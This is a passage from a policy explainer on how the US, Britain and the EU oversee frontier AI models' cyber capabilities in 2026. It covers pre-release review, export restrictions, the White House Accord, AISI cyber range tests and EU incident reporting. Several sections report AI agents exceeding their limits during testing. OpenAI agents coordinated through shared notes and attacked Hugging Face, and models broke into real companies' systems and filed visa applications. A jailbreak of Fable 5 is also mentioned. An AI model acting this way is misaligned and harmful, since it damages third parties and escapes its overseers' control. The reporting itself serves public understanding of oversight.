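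By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a lab can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the lab's secrets, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The White House had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

The 30 days in the order come before the lab gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does. A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

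Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads this as ruling out an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. The article also points out that section 3 creates a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

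The order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that has tested models since the Biden administration. On 5 May, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test before release. Within a week the announcement had been taken down, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI had been told to remove it while the White House worked on the order. On 26 June, Senator Budd asked in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that CAISI had also been told to stop publishing its test results. If those reports are right, the public lost its main official source of test results just as testing moved towards the NSA, which publishes very little.

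### The path of one model

Suppose a lab wants its trusted partners to start using a new model on 1 March. In January it asks the government whether the model is covered. Officials run the classified tests, and the NSA's director decides that it is.

The lab can then hand the model over from 30 January. The model should be nearly finished by then, because officials reportedly told companies in August to submit models as close to launch as possible. Under the framework described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the lab's own employees can use it only in limited ways.

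During February, the lab proposes partners, perhaps a bank and an electricity company, and officials accept them or suggest others. On 1 March, the partners begin searching their own systems for flaws. The lab releases the model to the public later, on a date it chooses.

The order does not specify what happens if officials and the lab disagree. If officials find something alarming on 28 February, they can ask the lab to wait, but the lab can refuse. The lab could also skip the process and release the model to everyone on 1 March without breaking the order. The order creates no rights that can be enforced in court, so a lab could not sue under it if the review took 40 days or if officials rejected a partner for no good reason.

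### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were now under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to reveal vulnerabilities in websites. The jailbreak worked only in narrow circumstances, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

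The letter barred foreign nationals, possibly including some of Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to be sure it complied. On 26 June the Commerce Department let the company give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, as Stratfor reported. Both models returned on 1 July.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how it did so in this case. The article's writer suspects that officials were punishing the company for its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether this is true. But the ban on foreigners was poorly suited to the danger, because if the jailbreak threatened American computer systems, American criminals would still have been free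 to use it.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. After it showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, they asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, on 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a green light for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model the next day.

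Neither case followed section 3. The government restricted Anthropic's models after their release, under a different law. OpenAI's 13-day delay came after trusted partners got access and before the public did, and the order sets no rules for that stage. Google's case was closer to what section 3 describes. The company said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

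### The summer's break-ins

Before the framework was ready, AI models began breaking into real companies' systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between 9 and 13 July.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a talk in which OpenAI's researchers traced the trouble to early May. They said agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents came to use the notes as a kind of message board, sharing partial exploits and dividing up the work.

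Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. In early August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access because a testing contractor, Irregular, had set up a test wrongly. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made changes. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the count is weak evidence of how often they would do this in normal use.

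The Indian Express linked these incidents to a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. The order's deadline would probably have led to a meeting around then anyway, but the break-ins made it more urgent. They happened while companies were testing models, so the planned government review, which starts 30 days before a nearly finished model goes to its first users, would come too late to prevent many such accidents. OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other notes two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

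### The August meeting and the unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not describe it. The next day, officials went through it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies. Three people told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

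Accounts differ on how much of the White House's AI framework the labs had seen before the meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the largest labs had not seen the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Altman said he had reviewed a draft without proposing specific changes, so Axios is probably right, at least about OpenAI.

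According to people briefed on the framework, it applies to closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but officials told companies that they might add them later.

This exclusion is a large gap in a programme meant to limit cyber threats, since some of the strongest open-weight models come from China. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). An American review also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. Early access could still give trusted partners time to repair their systems before a similar Chinese model appears.

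Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out American developers of open-weight models. Some of these developers expect the exclusion to mean fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Secrecy is also a practical problem because the programme needs companies to volunteer. People in the industry told Semafor, in *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, that companies that officials did not brief may stay away because they know too little about the process.

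The government and the labs do not have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early September Altman revealed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", a claim outsiders had no way to check.

### The request for the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement. It sued four agencies on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026) and narrowed its request later that month.

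On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

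| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, the 2015 information-sharing act, confidential government advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Confidential government advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners to labs | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 information-sharing act, confidential business information |

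The listed messages told labs which partners could use a covered model before its release. They began on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was finished. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, which suggests that labs usually propose partners and officials clear them. There were 28 messages in twelve weeks, so clearance seems to have become routine.

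The government's answer on legal authority was weaker, since the only record it identified was the draft executive order. Such an order can direct federal agencies, but it generally cannot give them new powers over private companies unless a law authorizes it.

The national security claim also fits poorly with what officials said in August. The June order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers only classified information, so it would apply only if the framework contains some classified material or officials classified it later. A judge may have to decide whether the exemption applies, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

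### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. A licensing system sets the standard a product must meet, decides who may have it early and controls when it goes on sale. In his view, the administration had taken on all three roles by August, without a law from Congress. Conner (2026) made this case in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal website Lawfare in October, and more fully in his article for the institute.

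Conner accepts that no single step created the system. But he argues that after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to pull two models, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request made two weeks later as more than a request. He thinks the export controls may have been legitimate, and that a different administration might have done the same. His main worry is secret favouritism. A president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, and nobody outside would know. He gives no evidence that anything like this has happened.

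Some conservatives and libertarians share his conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a disguised involuntary approval system and cited the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as proof. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's policy.

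OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, whereas a company that sells without a required licence breaks the law. To stop OpenAI, the government would have needed some other power, such as export controls, and OpenAI could have challenged their use in court. Just Security points out that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest. A lab might want government tests to get early warning of a problem or to reassure customers.

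Even so, Conner's description fits what happened in June, when government decisions determined who could use three frontier models. It probably still fits early access, since officials went on clearing trusted partners until at least mid-September. It is less clear whether labs now need approval for a general release. Altman's praise for the review of Astra doesn't settle the question, because a company that feared the government would also have reason to praise the review.

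### The case for voluntary and secret arrangements

The administration's main argument for a voluntary process is speed. Trump called off an earlier signing of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Officials can also revise a voluntary framework as models improve, without waiting for Congress.

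Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The security argument is strong for the benchmark, because a developer who knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry officials most. The argument also has some force for the list of partners. If the list were public, thieves who want an unreleased model would know whose systems to break into, and unauthorised users did reach Mythos Preview through an outside supplier. But Anthropic itself named Glasswing's launch partners.

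The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the definition of a covered model and the steps of a review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. De Mooy compares the framework with export rules, under which the government keeps its assessment methods secret but publishes thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that a company can look up whether its product is covered. For AI, she suggests a public measure based on computing power or on what a model can do.

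Such a measure would be crude and would need frequent updates. But the government could publish each new version, as it does with many other rules, and put a date on it. The framework's continual changes hardly justify keeping it secret.

Whether secrecy undermines the review depends on the review's purpose. If the aim is to let banks and utilities repair their systems before a model is released, the review can succeed without the public knowing anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the review should also assure people that someone other than the lab has checked the model. A secret result is of little use for that purpose.

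### The White House Accord

On 29 September, executives of six leading AI companies met Trump and signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and try to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. An independent auditor will also check the controls, and both will send reports to a committee of the company's board.

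The promise to monitor models during training addresses the summer's break-ins better than the framework does, because it applies long before a model is ready for release. But it depends on the companies keeping their word. Trump called the Accord's principles "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The Accord suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

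A company that dismissed its auditor would be abandoning the Accord, but that would not break any law. The Federal Trade Commission might act against it for misleading customers, but only if the company still claimed to be keeping its promise. The Biden administration relied on similar voluntary commitments in 2023, when models were far less capable. Some states have since gone further, including Illinois, which requires safety audits by law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the Accord's principles.

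The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The 2015 information-sharing act would probably not protect such agreements.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's approach to AI. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play in overseeing it.

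The group will consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards, according to a charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority. In an interview on 17 October, covered by MeriTalk, he gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. Clayton also said that companies are responsible if their AI products hack websites.

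A reporting duty of this kind would fill a gap in the federal incident-reporting rule due in early 2027, which doesn't require a lab to report that its own agent has broken into someone else's system, even though the lab may be the first to know. Clayton's proposal is also more specific than anything in the Accord. But a task force can only recommend such a duty, and Congress may have to pass a law to create it. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the group lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

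CISA is missing from the task force's leadership. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, wrote that the agency was "nowhere to be seen", although the task force is supposed to coordinate the government's contact with critical infrastructure, which is much of CISA's job. CISA still has some involvement, since the charter has the task force work with its parent department, and CISA's director still advises the NSA on which models are covered. CISA was also short of people, with about 250 prospective recruits awaiting security clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*, but it could still have sent its director. Without CISA in the leadership, the task force may design a reporting system that suits labs and intelligence agencies but is slow to warn a hospital or a water company.

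In November, Clayton also took over from Cairncross as acting National Cyber Director, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). He now oversees the intelligence agencies, runs the office that refused to release the framework and leads the group that will recommend how the government should oversee AI. Combining these roles may help agencies agree more quickly. If the group recommends more openness about who gets early access to frontier models, Clayton's own office will have to provide it.

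## How do other governments work with AI labs on cyber threats?

American companies build most of the strongest models, so other governments need those companies' cooperation, and sometimes the US government's, to find out what the models can do. Britain has obtained that cooperation and publishes much of what it learns, while the European Union has relied more on law.

| | Who can examine the models | Who convenes or questions companies | What the public sees | What is compulsory |
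|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Security agencies, if the lab volunteers | The Treasury, the White House and CISA | General warnings and few test results | Reports of serious cyberattacks, probably from early 2027 |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, if the lab cooperates | The Bank of England, with other authorities | Detailed test results and advice | New incident reports from financial firms, from March 2027 |
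| European Union | The European Commission, on request | The European Central Bank, for banks it supervises | The rules, but not most of the reports | Reports of exploited flaws from manufacturers, since September 2026 |

### Britain's published tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well frontier models can break into simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had completed the hardest one (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

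Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The corporate, management and research systems have separate Windows accounts, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. AISI did not plant a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

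Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. It had to recover the hash of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can often use on Windows in place of the password. AISI gave the models only this goal and no internet access.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
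| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. The models treated it as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

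The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and so was a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, which might have noticed an intruder at work for 15 hours. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI said the models had therefore started "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The next version will test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

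Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold than of whether it can get one. The comparison between models is more reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, never succeeded.

AISI also tracks progress with time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit on how much text it could process. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

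The institute depends on the labs for all this. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before its public release, and presumably only OpenAI could have supplied a version without safeguards. When the results came out, OpenAI said that the public version has stricter protections and that users must pass extra security checks to get wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

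### How British officials brief firms

The Bank of England briefed the financial sector about Mythos through an existing forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings financial firms together with the Bank, the Treasury, the NCSC and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The group met on 22 April, 15 days after American bank chiefs met Bessent. It invited insurers and exchanges as well as banks, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*, so it reached more kinds of firm than the American meeting did.

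Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group called the industry "prepared" after the meeting. Three weeks later, on 15 May, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury were less reassuring. They said publicly that current models already outperform a skilled human attacker, at greater speed and lower cost, and warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become steadily more exposed. They told boards to learn about the risk, and told firms to prepare to fix large numbers of flaws quickly, including those in suppliers' software and open-source code.

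By September some firms had tried this, and several told the FCA that finding flaws with AI had limited benefit when their own processes could not keep up with the results. Open-source maintainers have the same problem, but banks can hire more people to deal with it.

None of this created new legal duties. The May statement includes a note that it adds no new expectations, and the regulators said the same of guidance they proposed in November. But a bank cannot easily ignore its supervisor. The head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, said it would give cyber resilience "materially greater weight", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). Under the proposed guidance, firms would measure themselves against the NCSC's published framework.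 This gives British officials a way to follow up on their warnings without a new law each time the models improve.

Legally binding reporting rules take effect on 18 March 2027. Larger financial firms will have to tell regulators about a serious operational incident within 24 hours of deciding that it qualifies, and payment companies within four hours. According to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*, firms need not report near misses. A bank that uses Mythos to find a dangerous flaw and fixes it in time therefore doesn't have to report it, even if other banks run the same software.

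The NCSC advises everyone else, mostly in public. On 3 November it warned that an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure was likely within two years. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap". Cairncross also thought AI was mainly exposing old neglect.

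When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and patch the remaining exposed ones within hours. Few organisations patch anywhere near that fast, and those that did would have little time to test the patches first.

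Haigh also expects open models, which anyone can download, to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI has found that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. That forecast is uncertain because, as AISI cautioned, the measured gap does not show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The hard part is carrying it out, and the British government has announced some money for that: £60 million for the first phase of a Cyber Shield, which will use frontier AI to find and respond to threats across the country, and £70 million for a national vulnerability centre, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. By contrast,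 the order that created Gold Eagle came with no money. Neither British project was ready in time to prevent a large AI-assisted attack on the department that pays state benefits. The attack, in late November, kept millions of claimants out of many of the department's online services for days.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was planning for, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026)). They addressed company leaders rather than technicians, and urged them to get the basics right instead of buying more tools.

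The warning was general enough to publish, so it reached small firms that officials would not have invited to a meeting. It gave nobody access to a model and imposed no duties. British authorities had already told firms in the UK most of it in May. The joint version added the agreement of five governments, which may have helped security managers persuade sceptical boards to give them a budget.

The warning was awkwardly timed because it followed the June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's newest models, as IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* pointed out. The ban made no public distinction between adversaries and the four allies about to sign the warning with Washington. A British company could not use Fable 5 to search its own systems that week. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, after the ban ended, but the episode showed allied governments that an American decision could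 cut off access to the best defensive tools overnight.

### Access for Europe and Japan

Financial authorities elsewhere had less information about the model in spring. The European Central Bank prepared questions for the banks it supervises about how ready they were, according to SecurityBrief UK. A supervisor can ask such questions without having seen the model, but the answers will be harder to judge.

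At the request of the governor of the Bank of England, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The board is an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its members include the European Central Bank, the European Commission, and Japan's finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator. Anthropic decides what to tell these officials in a briefing, whereas AISI can choose its own tests and has found things that surprised it.

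Glasswing expanded in June to include organisations from more than 15 countries, so some firms may have known more about Mythos than their own governments did. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but that power was due to start only in August 2026, four months after the Mythos announcement. It would also be hard to use against a company that has not yet offered its model in Europe.

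Japan has cooperated more fully on handling flaws after someone finds them. On 15 July its computer emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, joined CISA, the NSA and the British and Dutch cyber agencies in publishing CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The guidance is for companies that make software or run online services. It recommends that they:

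- publish a policy on how to report a flaw
- promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith
- set out how staff will check reports, fix flaws and obtain CVE numbers
- bring in an outside coordinator, such as CISA, if they need one.

Companies should also set up a dedicated address for reports, because customer support staff may overlook, underestimate or accidentally reveal them, as TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* explains.

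This is good practice that large companies have followed for years. It matters more now because AI-assisted researchers are sending reports to smaller companies that may never have received one. With common guidance, a researcher in Tokyo also doesn't have to learn a different procedure for every supplier. However, the guidance is voluntary.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has gone furthest in making companies report. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products, from baby monitors to business software, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The requirement applies to companies of any size that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and covers products already on the market.

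Suppose a company makes refrigeration controllers and hears on Monday morning that someone has broken into a supermarket's freezers. It may take a short time to check. Once it is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, the clock starts:

| Report | Deadline for an exploited flaw | Deadline for a severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, naming the EU countries where the company knows the product is available | 24 hours | 24 hours |
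| Fuller notification, with a first assessment and any steps users can take | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The company files each report once, on a website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to the national response team in the country where the company has its main EU base, and that team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time. The company must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. National market authorities enforce the rules.

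The final report is due 14 days after a fix exists, so this reporting duty does not set a deadline for the fix. A manufacturer that has stopped supporting an old controller could file both early reports on time and still leave its customers exposed. Broader duties, including handling security problems for at least five years in most cases, apply only from December 2027.

The act does not cover medical devices, cars, aircraft or defence products. It also excludes open-source software that nobody makes money from, though organisations that support such software for commercial use will have limited reporting duties from 11 December 2027. Software that people use only through a browser does not count as a product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. By that rule, the act would not cover a chatbot on a website, though it could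 cover the same company's phone app.

The most important limit for AI is that a flaw has to be reported only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* confirms that this applies even to previously unknown flaws. Attackers exploit so few flaws that the act leaves out nearly everything AI finds. Anthropic would not have to report the thousands of confirmed flaws it has yet to pass on to maintainers, both because they are in other people's software and because nobody is known to be exploiting most of them.

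Leaving out unexploited flaws was probably the right choice. A duty to report all of them would overwhelm national teams with paperwork and give them a large secret store of ways to attack European systems. That store could be stolen, which is the same risk that worries Gold Eagle's critics. Reporting a flaw that attackers already know about reveals much less.

Even so, a report on a product sold across the EU could reach teams in 27 countries, and the exploited flaw it describes may not have a patch yet. In exceptional circumstances, the team that first receives the report can delay passing it on, and the manufacturer can ask that ENISA get only part of the information at first. These rules limit who learns about the flaw early, but a team that is warned late has less time to help its own hospitals and power companies.

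### What openness and legal duties cost

A private briefing can take place before a model's release, when a warning is most useful. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November but published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's public release. The prime minister saw the findings before publication, but most companies did not. Publishing before the release would have revealed an unannounced OpenAI product, and a lab that expected this might stop sharing its models for testing.

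In return, everyone eventually got the same information, including the reasons to doubt it. Without the published account of the router mistake, a bank executive might have believed that the models had broken in from outside. Other researchers can now debate the design, and people can compare the next model's results with these. The bankers who met Bessent in April received no such record, and the American agencies that test models under the unpublished framework have not produced one either.

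Attackers can also learn from the report what is possible and how little it costs. This probably matters less than it seems, because criminals can try the public models themselves, and the report does not give them a version without safeguards. The risk would be greater if AISI published a new attack technique in enough detail to copy. Britain does withhold details of some AI findings. In the same week, the NCSC discussed unpublished weaknesses in current encryption only in outline.

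Legal reporting duties are useful mainly for getting information from companies that would rather say nothing. A voluntary system relies on manufacturers that want to help, while the EU's rules also apply to those that are embarrassed or afraid of losing customers. The duties also slow companies down, partly because staff have to fill in a web form while they are dealing with an attack. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the platform's first version cannot accept reports automatically from a company's own systems.

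Making the law causes the larger delay. The EU published the act in November 2024, and its first reporting duties took effect 22 months later. During those months, models went from finding an occasional flaw to finding thousands. The act still does not require a lab to warn anyone that its next model can find that many, so European governments depend on the labs to tell them or on Britain to publish its tests.

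## What happened when AI labs reported weaknesses in current encryption?

On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. Officials did not identify the encryption or describe the weaknesses. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate finding about newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For days, many people, including some specialists, thought the two findings were the same.

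If the mathematics behind an encryption method has a weakness, each organisation has to find every place where it uses the method and switch to another, because no patch can fix the weakness. Replacements have been available since 2024, but large organisations need years to switch.

### What public-key encryption protects

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a network where others may be listening. Public-key encryption makes this possible by using calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, one of the most common methods, the easy step is multiplying two large prime numbers and the hard step is recovering the primes from the result, as Gongora explains in *Digital security*. With the usual 2,048-bit keys, recovering them would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it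 is getting closer*. Elliptic-curve cryptography serves the same purpose but relies on a different hard problem.

Digital signatures rely on similar mathematics. A browser uses them to check that a banking site is genuine, and a phone uses them to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge signatures could impersonate the bank or install malicious software on the phone.

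Nobody has proved that these problems are as hard as they seem, but cryptographers trust them because many people have tried and failed to solve them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody has built one yet.

Intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere collect huge amounts of encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends customers' passport images and face scans to an identity-checking company. A spy could copy that traffic today and read it in ten years, and the face scans would still be sensitive because customers can't change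 their faces as they would a stolen password.

If a government encrypts a list of informants in 2027 and has to keep it secret for 30 years, the encryption must resist every method that anyone invents before 2057. Switching to better encryption in 2031 would protect new messages, but not copies of the list that spies already have.

Post-quantum cryptography is meant to solve this problem. Its main methods rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. A typical one is finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two lattice standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both require computers to send more data than the old methods do. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*,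 calculate that two computers exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve.

### From private drafts to public rumours

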